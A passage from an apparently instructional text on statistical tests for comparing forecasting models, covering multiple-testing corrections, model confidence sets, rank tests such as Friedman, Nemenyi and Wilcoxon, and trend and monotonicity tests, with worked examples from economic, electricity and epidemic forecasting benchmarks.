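*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), on inflation forecasts, instead defines two families of tests at each horizon. One compares machine-learning models with a traditional economic model, and the other compares each model's errors using the data available at the time with its errors using revised data. Correcting within such families limits false findings for each question at each horizon, but not across the whole paper. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) compares models across many shares without a correction and tells readers to treat its significant p-values as exploratory.

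Monahan and da Silva (2026), in *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation*, compared three models' forecasts of particulate air pollution at 425 European stations. Three pairs of models and seven horizons make 21 Diebold-Mariano tests per station and 8,925 in all. They reduced the 21 tests at each station to one decision, then applied Benjamini-Hochberg at the 10% level and rejected equal accuracy at 83 stations. At that rate, about eight of the 83 rejections could be false. Reducing the family is legitimate if the decision at each station is a valid test, which it would not be if it were based on simply taking the smallest of the 21 p-values.

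### Methods that use the correlation between tests

Holm's procedure allows for the worst possible dependence between tests, which makes it too strict when they are strongly correlated. With 100 identical tests, the true family-wise error rate would be 0.05% instead of the intended 5%. Bootstrap methods instead estimate the correlation from the data.

*Evaluating Financial Tail Risk Forecasts* (Bauer, 2025) traces the development of these methods. Halbert White's Reality Check (2000) tests whether any of many models beats a given benchmark. It compares the largest average gain over the benchmark with the largest gain expected by chance. The test resamples the test period many times, using the same dates for all models to preserve their correlation. In each resample, it subtracts every model's observed average gain, so that no model has a true advantage, and records the largest gain that remains.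 The p-value is the share of resamples whose largest gain is at least as large as the observed one. If the models are nearly identical, the largest of 100 gains is hardly bigger than any one of them, and the correction is mild.

Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability divides each model's gain over the benchmark by its standard error and reduces the influence of models that are clearly worse than the benchmark. It establishes only that at least one model is better. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf's stepwise method, also from 2005, identifies which models are better. Like Holm's procedure, it rejects the hypotheses with the strongest evidence against them, then recomputes the threshold for the rest.

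A joint test can also replace repeated pairwise tests when there is no benchmark. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026), a survey of probabilistic forecasting, describes how Roberto Mariano and Daniel Preve extended the Diebold-Mariano test in 2012 to check whether several models are all equally accurate. Rejecting equal accuracy does not identify which model is worse. Rank tests, covered next, have their own follow-up, the Nemenyi threshold for differences in mean rank.

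### The model confidence set

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, proposed a method that needs no benchmark and returns a set of models that contains the best one, or all the best ones if several tie, with a chosen probability such as 90%. The best model is the one with the lowest expected loss, so a different loss function can give a different set.

The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects, it removes the worst model and tests the rest again, and it stops at the first test that does not reject. One common test statistic is the largest Diebold-Mariano statistic over all pairs,

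$$T_R = \max_{i,j} \frac{|\bar d_{ij}|}{\widehat{\text{se}}(\bar d_{ij})},$$

where $\bar d_{ij}$ is the average loss differential between models *i* and *j* and the denominator is its standard error. Another, $T_{\max}$, compares each model's loss with the average over the models still in the set. The critical values come from a bootstrap. *Realized Tail-Risk Conditional Autoregressive Expectile Models* (2026), for example, uses 5,000 resamples built from blocks of at least three consecutive days.

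Repeated testing does not raise the probability of eliminating a truly best model above α here. The first such error has probability at most α, and later ones can happen only in studies where the first has already occurred.

Each model also receives a p-value, which is the largest p-value from any test up to the model's removal. A model belongs to the 90% set if its p-value is at least 0.10. Hansen and colleagues illustrate this with the following numbers.

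| Order of removal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value of the test | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.25 | … | 1.00 |
| Model's p-value | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.25 | … | 1.00 |

The 95% set leaves out the first four models. It keeps the sixth, despite a test p-value of 0.04, because the procedure stopped at the fifth. The 90% set leaves out the first six. A higher confidence level therefore gives a larger set, just as it gives a wider confidence interval. A model's p-value is not the probability that it is the best.

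A large set usually means the data contain little information. Hansen and colleagues applied the method to US inflation forecasts over two periods. Few models survived in the earlier period, when inflation was volatile, while the data from the later, calmer period separated the models poorly. Even so, the set never included a forecast that repeats last month's inflation rate. A forecast that repeats the past year's rate had the lowest squared error in the calm period. Two earlier studies had used different "no-change" forecasts, which is why they disagreed about whether such a forecast was hard to beat.

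The size of the set also depends on how researchers evaluate the models. At the pollution stations, Monahan and da Silva found that all three models stayed in the set in 65.3% of station-horizon combinations when they moved the forecast origin forward and refitted the models, but in only 9.1% when they used a single split between training and test data.

*Online Conditional Vine Copulas* (2026) has a much clearer result. It compares nine models of electricity demand with four scoring rules, and the same model is the only one in the 90% set under every rule. Under one rule, however, two other models have p-values of 0.068 and 0.057 with $T_R$, so a 95% set would have kept all three. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026) uses the method to avoid 55 pairwise tests among 11 models. It reports an 80% set, which removes models more readily than a 90% or 95% set.

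A model in the model confidence set is not necessarily good, because the procedure only compares the models the researcher entered. If most of them are very poor, those left in the set may only be less poor. The method can also fail when a few observations determine the losses. Bauer simulated forecasts of extreme financial losses, such as those expected on the worst 1% of days. With up to two years of test data, the Diebold-Mariano test and the model confidence set rarely detected models that underestimated the risk, and they sometimes rejected equal performance in favour of the worse model.

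### Do any economists forecast better than their peers?

Qu and colleagues used corrections of this kind to look for exceptional economic forecasters. They took monthly forecasts of 14 US variables, such as inflation, unemployment and housing starts, from a Bloomberg survey. They required at least five forecasts per firm, which left 1,001 combinations of firm and variable.

The researchers used two benchmarks, an autoregressive model and the average of all forecasters in the survey. They ran a bootstrap test on the largest gain over the benchmark, similar to the Reality Check but designed for more comparisons than there are dates. They used the 10% level because the test rejected less often than it should in simulations.

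After correction, 49 firms forecast at least one variable significantly better than the autoregressive model, and no forecaster was significantly worse. In uncorrected tests, four forecasters were significantly worse than the model on unemployment, but about seven of the 149 comparisons would be significant by chance if the forecasts were equally accurate.

The average of all forecasters was much harder to beat. In uncorrected one-sided tests at the 5% level, at most three firms were significantly better than the average for any variable, or at most 42 cases in total. Chance would have produced about 50 if every firm had been as accurate as the average. After correction, one firm remained, for its forecasts of monthly job growth, and it had a short record. When the researchers required at least 25 forecasts per firm, none remained. No firm beat the average significantly when they pooled its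 results over several variables, either.

Separate tests for each calendar year found at least one firm better than the average in three of 17 years. Each test corrected for the number of firms but not for the number of years. If the years are independent and no firm is truly better, three or more such results at the 10% level would occur in up to 24% of studies.

The procedure may have found no superior forecasters because it had low power, since correcting for a thousand comparisons requires large gains. But with at least 25 forecasts per firm, the same procedure found 11 cases of a firm being significantly worse than the average, so it could detect some differences. Dividing each gain by a measure of its variability also mattered, because without that step the bootstrap found no forecaster better than the autoregressive model.

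Most of these economists do have forecasting skill, since they outperform the autoregressive model. The average forecast is hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel in it. For most variables, its squared error was modestly lower than the typical firm's, so someone choosing a forecast would lose little by using the average and would have no reliable way to pick a better firm.

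## Rank tests for several models on the same series

The tests described so far use the size of each loss, so one volatile series can decide the result, and series in different units need a common scale. Rank tests avoid both problems. On each series, the researcher gives rank 1 to the model with the lowest loss, rank 2 to the next, and so on. Tied models each get the average of the ranks they would otherwise fill. Each series ranked this way is called a block.

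The table extends the running example to six series and adds a fourth model, ETS, a classical exponential smoothing method that weights recent observations most heavily. Ranks are in brackets.

| Series | Small | Medium | Large | ETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | 0.94 (3) | 0.91 (2) | 0.87 (1) | 0.98 (4) |
| Bus passengers | 0.79 (2) | 0.81 (3) | 0.78 (1) | 0.90 (4) |
| Hospital admissions | 1.03 (3) | 1.01 (2) | 0.94 (1) | 1.04 (4) |
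| Regional electricity load | 0.72 (2) | 0.71 (1) | 0.77 (4) | 0.75 (3) |
| Supermarket sales | 0.88 (3) | 0.84 (2) | 0.80 (1) | 0.93 (4) |
| Web traffic | 0.97 (4) | 0.92 (2) | 0.90 (1) | 0.95 (3) |
| Average loss | 0.888 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.925 |
| Mean rank | 2.83 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3.67 |

If Large's loss on regional load were 7.70 instead of 0.77, its average loss would be 2.00, by far the worst, but its mean rank would still be 1.50. Ranks' insensitivity to the size of an error is an advantage if a faulty meter caused the error, but a serious drawback if Large really makes such errors.

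Machine-learning researchers adopted rank tests largely through Demšar (2006), *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. Demšar reviewed five years of papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that between a quarter and a half used a statistical procedure to compare methods, and that few corrected for multiple comparisons. Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon test for comparing two models and the Friedman test for more than two.

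### The Friedman test

The Friedman test, which the economist Milton Friedman published in 1937, checks whether the mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With $k$ models, $N$ series and mean ranks $\bar R_j$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j - \frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2.$$

If all the models are equally accurate, every mean rank should be near $(k+1)/2$, here 2.5, and the sum of the squared distances from that value should be near zero. In the example the sum is 2.72, so the statistic is 3.6 × 2.72 = 9.8. For large samples the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.020.

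Ronald Iman and James Davenport showed in 1980 that this approximation rejects too rarely. They proposed

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F},$$

which follows the F distribution with $k-1$ and $(k-1)(N-1)$ degrees of freedom. Here it is 5 × 9.8 / (18 − 9.8) = 5.98, with a p-value of 0.007. Demšar's rule of thumb for using the chi-squared distribution is more than ten datasets and more than five models. Smaller studies can use exact tables, which put the 5% threshold for four models and six series at 7.6. By all three methods, the four models are not equally accurate.

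### The Nemenyi test and the critical-difference diagram

The Friedman test does not identify which models differ. The Nemenyi test, from 1963, compares every pair and calls two models different if their mean ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two mean ranks when every ordering of the models is equally likely. The multiplier $q$ adjusts for comparing all pairs of models at once. At the 5% level it is 1.96 for two models, 2.343 for three and 2.569 for four. In the example, CD is 2.569 × 0.745 = 1.91, so only Large and ETS, which are 2.17 ranks apart, differ significantly.

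Demšar introduced the critical-difference diagram to show the results of rank tests. It places each model on an axis by its mean rank and joins models with a bar if their mean ranks do not differ significantly.

```
1         2         3         4
|---------|---------|---------|
     L    M       S        E
     ==============
          ==================
```

The upper bar covers Large, Medium and Small, and the lower one covers Medium, Small and ETS. Models that share a bar are not necessarily equally good. If Large and ETS differ, Medium cannot be equal to both, so the overlap shows only that six series are too few to tell whether Medium differs from Large, from ETS or from both.

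The Friedman test can also detect a difference among the models when the Nemenyi test detects none between any pair. Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets and obtained an F statistic of 3.69, above the 5% threshold of 2.85. The largest gap between mean ranks was 1.18, below the Nemenyi critical difference of 1.25. Testing only whether tuning improved on the untuned program would have required three comparisons instead of six. The multiplier would then have been 2.394 and the critical difference 1.17, making the gap significant.

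### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

Frank Wilcoxon's 1945 test compares two models and keeps some information about the size of their loss differentials. The researcher calculates the loss differential on each series, ranks the differentials by absolute size, and adds up the ranks separately for the series each model wins.

The Large minus ETS differentials are −0.11, −0.12, −0.10, +0.02, −0.13 and −0.05. ETS's only win is the smallest difference in absolute value, so its rank sum is 1 and Large's is 20. If the models are equally accurate, each of the 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs is equally likely. Two of them give ETS a rank sum of 1 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 4/64 = 0.063. The common normal approximation gives 0.046, which would wrongly make the result significant at the 5% level. Small studies therefore need the exact calculation.

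On the same six numbers, a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.017, and the sign test, which counts only wins, gives 0.22. The Wilcoxon test uses less of the data than the t-test and assumes less about it, and the sign test uses and assumes even less. The Wilcoxon test still requires differences of comparable size across series, so researchers should apply it to scaled losses, not to a mixture of losses in kilowatt-hours and passengers.

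Demšar compared the tests on 1,000 random selections of ten datasets from a collection of 40. The Wilcoxon test rejected equal performance more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test rejected least often. Nobody knows the true differences between real classifiers, so some of the Wilcoxon test's extra rejections could be false, which weakens the evidence for it.

### How a third model changes the verdict on two others

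Medium beat ETS on all six series, with a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.031. Large beat ETS on only five, with a p-value of 0.063. In the Nemenyi test, however, Large differs significantly from ETS but Medium does not. Large and ETS are three ranks apart on four of the six series, because Medium and Small lie between them. A win counts for more in the Nemenyi test when other models rank between the two being compared.

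Suppose models A and B each win on 24 of 48 series, so their mean ranks are equal and no rank test would find a difference between them. A researcher then adds C, a weaker version of A that beats B whenever A does.

| Model | Rank on the 24 series A wins | Rank on the 24 series B wins | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2.0 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The Friedman test rejects the null hypothesis (p < 0.0001). The critical difference is 2.343 × √(12/288) = 0.48, so the gap of 0.5 between A and B is now significant, although neither model's forecasts have changed. Papers often include weaker variants of their own model, which can create a lead over a rival in this way.

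Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, give a similar example and argue that researchers should stop using mean-rank tests. They also show the opposite error. The scores of two simulated models on 20 datasets differ by 1.5 standard deviations, and a sign test detects this 94% of the time. When three much better models are added to the comparison, the mean-rank test detects the difference only 4.6% of the time, because the gap in mean rank between the first two models is unchanged but the standard error in the formula is √5 times as large.

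The problem also appears in real results from Benavoli and colleagues, who compared seven classifiers on 54 datasets. They tested naive Bayes and a refinement of it, hidden naive Bayes, alongside every possible pair of the other five classifiers. The mean-rank test found a significant difference between naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes in seven of the ten resulting groups. The test is flawed because its critical difference assumes every ordering of the models is equally likely, which the Friedman test has just rejected.

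### Pairwise Wilcoxon tests and their limits

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair of models with the Wilcoxon or sign test and correcting the p-values, for example by Holm's procedure. The Wilcoxon p-value for the two naive Bayes classifiers is 0.0002 regardless of which other classifiers are in the study. Adding a model can still change whether a difference is significant after correction, because more pairs mean a stricter threshold, but it can no longer create a difference between two others by shifting their ranks.

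With this remedy, no pair of models can differ significantly in the six-series example. Even when one model beats another on every series, the p-value is 2/64 = 0.031, and the smallest of the six p-values must be at most 0.0083. At least eight series are needed for any pair to pass.

The Wilcoxon test also assumes that the differentials are symmetric around their centre. Suppose A beats B by about 0.01 on 35 of 40 series and loses by about 0.07 on the other five. Their average losses are the same, but the Wilcoxon p-value is about 0.003. The small p-value reflects A's frequent small wins, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence that A has a lower average loss. The sign test does not assume symmetry, but it has less power.

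### Twenty-four forecasting methods in 38 homes

Neupane (2026) used all these tests in *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City*. The benchmark covers 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq, and 24 configurations. These are models with or without weather data, plus two ensembles that average several models. Each configuration forecast the next 30 days from 48 weekly origins. The loss was a scaled continuous ranked probability score, which evaluates the whole predicted distribution. Neupane averaged it over the origins, so each home was one block.

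The Friedman test rejected equal performance at the one-day, one-week and 30-day horizons. The critical difference was 5.90 ranks. Neupane then compared the best-ranked configuration with the other 23 using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. The table shows some of the one-week results. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-Bolt are foundation models.

| Configuration | Average loss | Mean rank | Wilcoxon verdict against the first row |
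|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble without weather | 0.531 | 3.55 | |
| Chronos-2 | 0.528 | 3.74 | No significant difference |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.529 | 3.87 | No significant difference |
| Ensemble with weather | 0.534 | 4.95 | Significantly worse |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.533 | 5.13 | No significant difference |
| ETS, selected automatically | 0.543 | 8.05 | Significantly worse |
| Repeat last week | 0.696 | 22.76 | Significantly worse |

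In the Nemenyi test, the best ensemble does not differ significantly from the eight other configurations with mean ranks below 9.45. In the Wilcoxon tests, that number falls to three. The Wilcoxon tests also show that the ensemble with weather is significantly worse than the ensemble without it, but Chronos-Bolt is not, even though its mean rank is worse than that of the ensemble with weather. The two ensembles have related members, so the differences between them are probably small but consistent. The ensemble with weather had the lower loss in only 26% of the homes. The gap in average loss is about 0.6%, which is significant but hardly matters in practice.

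Mean ranks also depend on which other models are in the comparison. In the first two rows, the ensemble has a better mean rank than Chronos-2, but it beat Chronos-2 in only 39% of the homes. If the study had compared only these two models, Chronos-2 would have ranked first.

One day ahead, Chronos-2 had a mean rank of 4.66 and was significantly better than all 23 other models, including the ensemble without weather, which had a mean rank of 5.39. Thirty days ahead, the ensemble with weather came first but was not significantly better than Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 or the ensemble without weather.

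The p-values are too small for two reasons. Neupane picked the best-ranked of 24 configurations using the same data as the tests, which biases the comparisons in favour of that configuration. Correcting for 23 tests does not account for this choice. The 38 homes are also not fully independent, because they share one city and one test year, and every model's error jumped when the heating season began in December 2024. The results apply most directly to similar homes in the same year.

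Independence between datasets is a larger concern in *EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ranks 15 models on 40 epidemic datasets. The Friedman test rejected equal accuracy at every horizon. A follow-up test that compares each model with the best-ranked one found no significant difference between the two foundation models, TimesFM and Chronos-2. But 21 of the 40 datasets record COVID-19, mostly in overlapping periods, so the 40 datasets provide less evidence than 40 independent epidemics would.

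### Putting magnitude back into the ranks

Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, multiply each rank by a weight that grows as a model's score approaches the worst on that dataset. For a score $y$ where higher is better, such as accuracy, the weight is

$$w = \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{y-y_{\min}}.$$

The best model has weight 1. The formula would divide by zero for the worst model, which instead gets the largest weight among the others plus an extra penalty. The method also rescales the critical difference by the spread of the weighted ranks.

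In one of the paper's six invented scenarios, model B beats A by 0.0001 on 30 datasets, but on the other ten B has an accuracy of 0.15 and A has 0.90. A third model, C, scores 0.75 throughout. Ordinary mean ranks favour B (1.50 against 1.75 for A), while the weighted ranks favour A (1.75 against 1.88 for B). The correction is modest because A still drops a whole rank for each tiny loss.

The weights also depend on the worst model in the study. Adding a fourth model with an accuracy of zero raises B's weighted mean rank from 1.88 to 5.25 and leaves A's at 1.75. The method therefore keeps the weakness that Benavoli and colleagues criticised and can make it worse. Rajabinasab and colleagues do not measure its false positive rate, and they advise basing rejections on Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction.

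### Win rates and skill scores with bootstrap intervals

Shchur and colleagues chose a different approach for the 100 tasks of *fev-bench*. They consider the Nemenyi test too conservative and object that it gives only a yes or no, without the size of the difference. Their benchmark reports two numbers for each pair of models. The pairwise win rate is the share of tasks on which A has the lower error, with ties counting half. The skill score is the average reduction in error,

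$$S_{AB} = 1-\exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\ln\frac{E_{rA}}{E_{rB}}\right),$$

where $E_{rA}$ is model A's error on task $r$ and $R$ is the number of tasks. Averaging the logarithms makes a halved error on one task cancel a doubled error on another. The benchmark limits each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme task cannot dominate.

The 95% confidence intervals for the win rate and skill score come from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the 100 tasks. Each resample keeps the errors of all models on a task together, so the comparison stays paired. A difference is significant if the interval excludes 50% for the win rate or zero for the skill score. With 100 independent tasks, an observed win rate of 60% has an interval of roughly 50% to 70%, so smaller leads are usually inconclusive.

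The benchmark also ranks its 21 models by average win rate against all the others. This is the mean rank on another scale, since a model with average win rate $W$ among $M$ models has a mean rank of $1+(M-1)(1-W)$. Like the mean rank, it therefore depends on the set of models, while the pairwise numbers do not.

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score against the seasonal naive forecast |
|---|---|---|
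| Chronos-2 | 91.4% | 47.3% |
| TiRex | 83.3% | 42.6% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 79.6% | 42.2% |
| Automatic ETS | 33.0% | −26.8% |
| Seasonal naive | 19.6% | 0% |

These results are for probabilistic forecasts. The last two rows show that ranks don't measure the size of errors. Automatic ETS has a higher average win rate than the seasonal naive forecast, but its typical error is 26.8% larger, probably because a few of its forecasts were extremely bad.

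The pairwise intervals separate Chronos-2 from the other models but not TiRex from TimesFM-2.5. Part of the small gap between these two arises because the benchmark replaces a model's score with that of Chronos-Bolt on any task whose data the model was trained on. This happened on ten tasks for TimesFM-2.5 and one for TiRex. Shchur and colleagues also compared the models after excluding one with too many overlaps and dropping the ten tasks on which at least one of the others had an overlap. The skill scores of the two were then 43.1% and 43.0%.

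The intervals are probably too narrow, because the bootstrap treats the tasks as independent. Several tasks use the same records at different frequencies, including four from one set of electricity transformers and four from the Texas power grid. Resampling all tasks from a source together, as in the cluster bootstrap described earlier, would account for this. Chronos-2's lead is large enough that it may well remain clear with wider intervals, but smaller leads might not.

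## The Jonckheere-Terpstra test for an ordered trend

Reordering the models does not change the Friedman statistic, so the Friedman test cannot use a prediction about their order. Trend tests can use such a prediction, for example that losses fall as models get larger, but the researcher has to choose the order before seeing any losses.

The Jonckheere-Terpstra test is the usual trend test for independent groups, where each group contains different models and small models are not paired with large ones. Terpstra introduced it in *The Asymptotic Normality and Consistency of Kendall's Test Against Trend* (1952) as an extension of a rank correlation test to several observations per group. Jonckheere published it independently in 1954. The null hypothesis is that the losses in all groups come from the same distribution. The alternative is that losses never rise from one group to the next and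 are lower in the last group than in the first.

### Counting pairs

The statistic *J* counts pairs of models from different groups in which the larger model has the lower loss. Write $U_{ij}$ for the number of such pairs between group $i$ and a later group $j$, $n_i$ for the number of models in group $i$, and $N$ for the total. Then

$$J=\sum_{i<j}U_{ij},\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{N^2-\sum_i n_i^2}{4},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{N^2(2N+3)-\sum_i n_i^2(2n_i+3)}{72}.$$

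The mean and variance hold under the null hypothesis. Each pair is then equally likely to be in either order, so the mean is half the number of pairs.

Suppose a researcher scores nine independently developed models on the same series and averages each model's scaled loss. Each model's number of parameters, in millions, is in brackets.

| Group | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 10 million) | 0.92 (2), 0.84 (5), 0.89 (8) | 0.883 |
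| Medium (10 to 100 million) | 0.87 (20), 0.81 (45), 0.85 (90) | 0.843 |
| Large (over 100 million) | 0.88 (110), 0.78 (300), 0.80 (700) | 0.820 |

Each two groups form nine pairs, which makes 27 in all. Seven of the Small-Medium pairs, eight of the Small-Large pairs and six of the Medium-Large pairs are in the predicted order, so *J* is 21. Under the null hypothesis, *J* has a mean of (81 − 27)/4 = 13.5, a variance of (1,701 − 243)/72 = 20.25 and a standard deviation of 4.5. That gives *z* = 7.5/4.5 = 1.67 and a one-sided p-value of 0.048. By this normal approximation, 21 is the smallest value of *J* that is significant at the 5% level.

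The exact calculation gives a threshold of 22 pairs, with a p-value of 0.037. Nine ranks can fall into three groups of three in 1,680 ways, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. In 103 of them *J* is 21 or more, so the exact p-value for 21 pairs is 0.061. Subtracting half a pair from *J* before computing *z* brings the approximate p-value to 0.060.

The Kruskal-Wallis test, the counterpart of the Friedman test for independent groups, tests for any difference between the groups, regardless of their order. On these nine losses its p-value is 0.25. The trend test gives a much lower p-value because it tests only for a trend in the predicted direction, and it loses that advantage if the prediction is wrong.

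A tied pair adds one half to *J*. The running example has one tie, because Small with seed 2 and Medium with seed 1 both have an average loss of 0.88. With two runs at each of three sizes, there are 12 pairs of runs with different sizes, and *J* is 8.5, compared with a mean of 6 under the null hypothesis. Ties slightly reduce the variance, and the formula in the SAS statistics software manual *The FREQ Procedure* gives a standard deviation of 2.48. The one-sided p-value is about 0.16.

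The independent unit is the trained model, so each model contributes one average loss, however many series it forecasts. When a developer trains small, medium and large versions on the same data, the groups are not independent. Page's test, covered in the next section, suits such matched designs.

### Other ways to weigh the pairs

*J* gives every pair equal weight. A modified version counts a Small-Large pair twice because those groups are two steps apart. *A New Powerful Nonparametric Rank Test for Ordered Alternative Problem* (Shan, Young and Kang, 2014) presents a test that weights each correctly ordered pair by the difference in rank between its two members.

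The p-value can depend heavily on the choice of statistic and approximation. Altunkaynak and Gamgam (2020), in *npordtests*, applied a range of trend tests to 16 invented numbers from Jonckheere's paper, in four groups of four. The Jonckheere-Terpstra test gave *J* = 71 against a mean of 48, with a p-value of 0.016. The modified version gave 0.027, and the other tests ranged from 0.074 down to 0.00000002. The smallest value comes from a normal approximation and is lower than the true p-value can be. There are 63,063,000 ways to divide 16 ranks into four groups of four, and at least two of them, the observed one and the perfectly ordered one, are at least as extreme as the data. The true p-value is therefore at least 0.00000003, and probably far larger.

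### Patterns that mislead the test

Suppose the relation between model size and error is U-shaped, with medium models the most accurate and small and large ones equally good. The Small-Medium pairs then tend to be in the predicted order, the Medium-Large pairs tend to be in the wrong order to the same degree, and the Small-Large pairs split evenly. *J* therefore averages 13.5, its expected value under the null hypothesis, however far ahead the medium models are.

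The opposite error occurs if large models are worse than medium ones but still better than small ones. With ten models per group and no overlap in accuracy between groups, 200 of the 300 pairs are in the predicted order, compared with a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 26.3 expected under the null hypothesis. The p-value is 0.029, even though accuracy gets worse from medium to large.

The test is likely to give a significant result even when accuracy improves from small to medium models and then levels off. If every small model is worse than all the others, and medium and large models are equally accurate, the 18 pairs that include a small model are certain to be in the predicted order. Reaching the 22 pairs needed for significance then takes only four of the nine Medium-Large pairs, which happens by chance 65% of the time.

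Shan and colleagues ran simulations that show how little the test distinguishes these shapes. They drew normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1 for three groups and tested for a rise at the 5% level. The table shows how often the Jonckheere-Terpstra test rejected the null hypothesis.

| True group means | Group sizes 10, 10, 10 | 10, 15, 20 | 30, 20, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (no difference) | 5% | 4% | 5% |
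| 0, 0.5, 1 (steady rise) | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| 0, 1, 1 (step, then plateau) | 64% | 61% | 97% |
| 0, 1, 0.5 (rise, then fall) | 22% | 10% | 79% |

The last row depends heavily on group sizes because *J* counts pairs. With groups of 30, 20 and 10, 600 of the 1,100 pairs compare the first group with the second, where the values rise most, and only 200 compare the second with the third, where they fall. With groups of 10, 15 and 20, almost half the pairs compare the second group with the third. The new test by Shan and colleagues has slightly more power for the steady rise with equal groups, 68% against 66%, but it also rejects more often for the rise and fall, 29% against 22%.

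**A trend opposite to the predicted one.** If the Small and Large labels in the nine-model example were swapped, *J* would be 6 and the one-sided p-value 0.96. This result would not support the prediction or show that the groups are equal. SAS can hide the reversal because it reports the one-sided p-value for the direction of the observed trend. Here that p-value is 0.048, for losses that rise with size. A researcher who rejects whenever the reported p-value is below 0.05 has a false positive rate of about 10%. A two-sided test avoids the problem, but with nine models it needs 23 pairs in order, instead of 22, to reject. SAS also sorts groups by their stored labels by default, so it would test models labelled Small, Base and Large in the order Base, Large, Small.

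**Unequal spread.** The null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical, so groups with the same typical loss but different spreads violate it. Suppose all the groups have the same median, but the small models vary so widely that each is equally likely to be worse or better than all six models in the other groups. The threshold of 22 pairs then gives 8.1% false positives instead of 3.7%. If the medium models vary this widely instead, *J* cannot exceed 18, so the test never rejects.

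*Testing Against Tree Ordered Alternatives in One-way ANOVA* (2025) allows for unequal variances in a related problem, where several groups may each improve on one control group. Its three tests use critical values simulated from each group's own estimated variance. In simulations, false positive rates stayed near 5%, except for one of the tests in small samples.

**Size groups chosen after seeing the data.** The large group's worst model has 110 million parameters. If the researcher moves the upper boundary from 100 to 120 million, that model joins the medium group, and 23 of the 26 between-group pairs are then in the predicted order. The exact p-value falls from 0.061 to 0.013, even though the losses are the same. Nine models sorted by size can be cut into three consecutive groups in 28 ways, so a researcher who tries several groupings is running a family of tests.

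When all the models differ in size, each can be its own group, so there are no group boundaries to choose. In the example, 27 of the 36 pairs are then in the predicted order, which gives an exact p-value of 0.038. The researcher still has to choose this version of the test in advance.

### Equality and monotonicity

The null hypothesis of equal groups and the alternative of an ordered trend do not cover all the possibilities. Accuracy can also rise and fall, or improve at some steps and worsen at others. Terpstra proved which patterns the test detects as the groups grow. Write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that a model from the later group $j$ has a lower loss than one from group $i$. With enough models, the test is almost certain to reject if

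$$\sum_{i<j} n_i n_j\,(2P_{ij}-1) > 0$$

by a margin that does not shrink too fast. The condition concerns the sum, so a large gain at one step can outweigh a loss at another.

A significant result supports an overall tendency for larger models to have lower losses, but does not prove an improvement at every step. A non-significant result can come from equal accuracy, a U-shaped trend, a trend in the wrong direction or too few models, so it does not disprove a steady improvement.

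### Tests of every step

Economists face the same problem when a theory predicts that average returns rise with risk. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Monotonicity in asset returns*, proposed the monotonic-relation test, which looks at the smallest step between neighbouring groups. Applied to forecasting, it needs a sequence of dates on which every model size is scored. For each step up in size, the researcher computes the average fall in loss and divides it by its standard error, giving $t_1, \dots, t_K$ for $K$ steps. The test statistic is

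$$t_{\min}=\min(t_1,\dots,t_K).$$

If the smallest step is clearly positive, every step is an improvement. The critical value comes from a bootstrap like the one in White's Reality Check, run here with every true step set to zero.

Patton and Timmermann found cases where testing the whole pattern leads to a different conclusion than comparing only the two extremes. US Treasury bills with 11 months to maturity earned significantly more than two-month bills between 1964 and 2001, but returns dipped between nine and ten months, and the monotonic-relation test did not support a steady rise. For shares grouped by their sensitivity to the market, the top and bottom groups did not differ significantly, but the test did support a rising pattern.

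Romano and Wolf (2013), in *Testing for monotonicity in expected asset returns*, showed that the test can fail badly when only some steps are improvements. Its null hypothesis is that no step is an improvement, and its alternative is that every step is one, so it assumes that mixed patterns don't occur. If ten independent steps are all truly zero, the smallest of the ten estimates is usually well below zero, and the 5% critical value is about −0.65. If nine steps are instead large improvements and the tenth is zero, the test rejects the null whenever the tenth estimate exceeds −0.65, which happens in 74% of studies. In Romano and Wolf's simulations with 120 observations, the test wrongly found an improvement at every step up to about 70% of the time. It can do so even when one of the observed steps goes the wrong way.

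By the same reasoning, the false positive rate can be as high as 22% with three model sizes and two independent steps. The rate is higher if the estimated steps are negatively correlated, as they often are because both involve the medium size.

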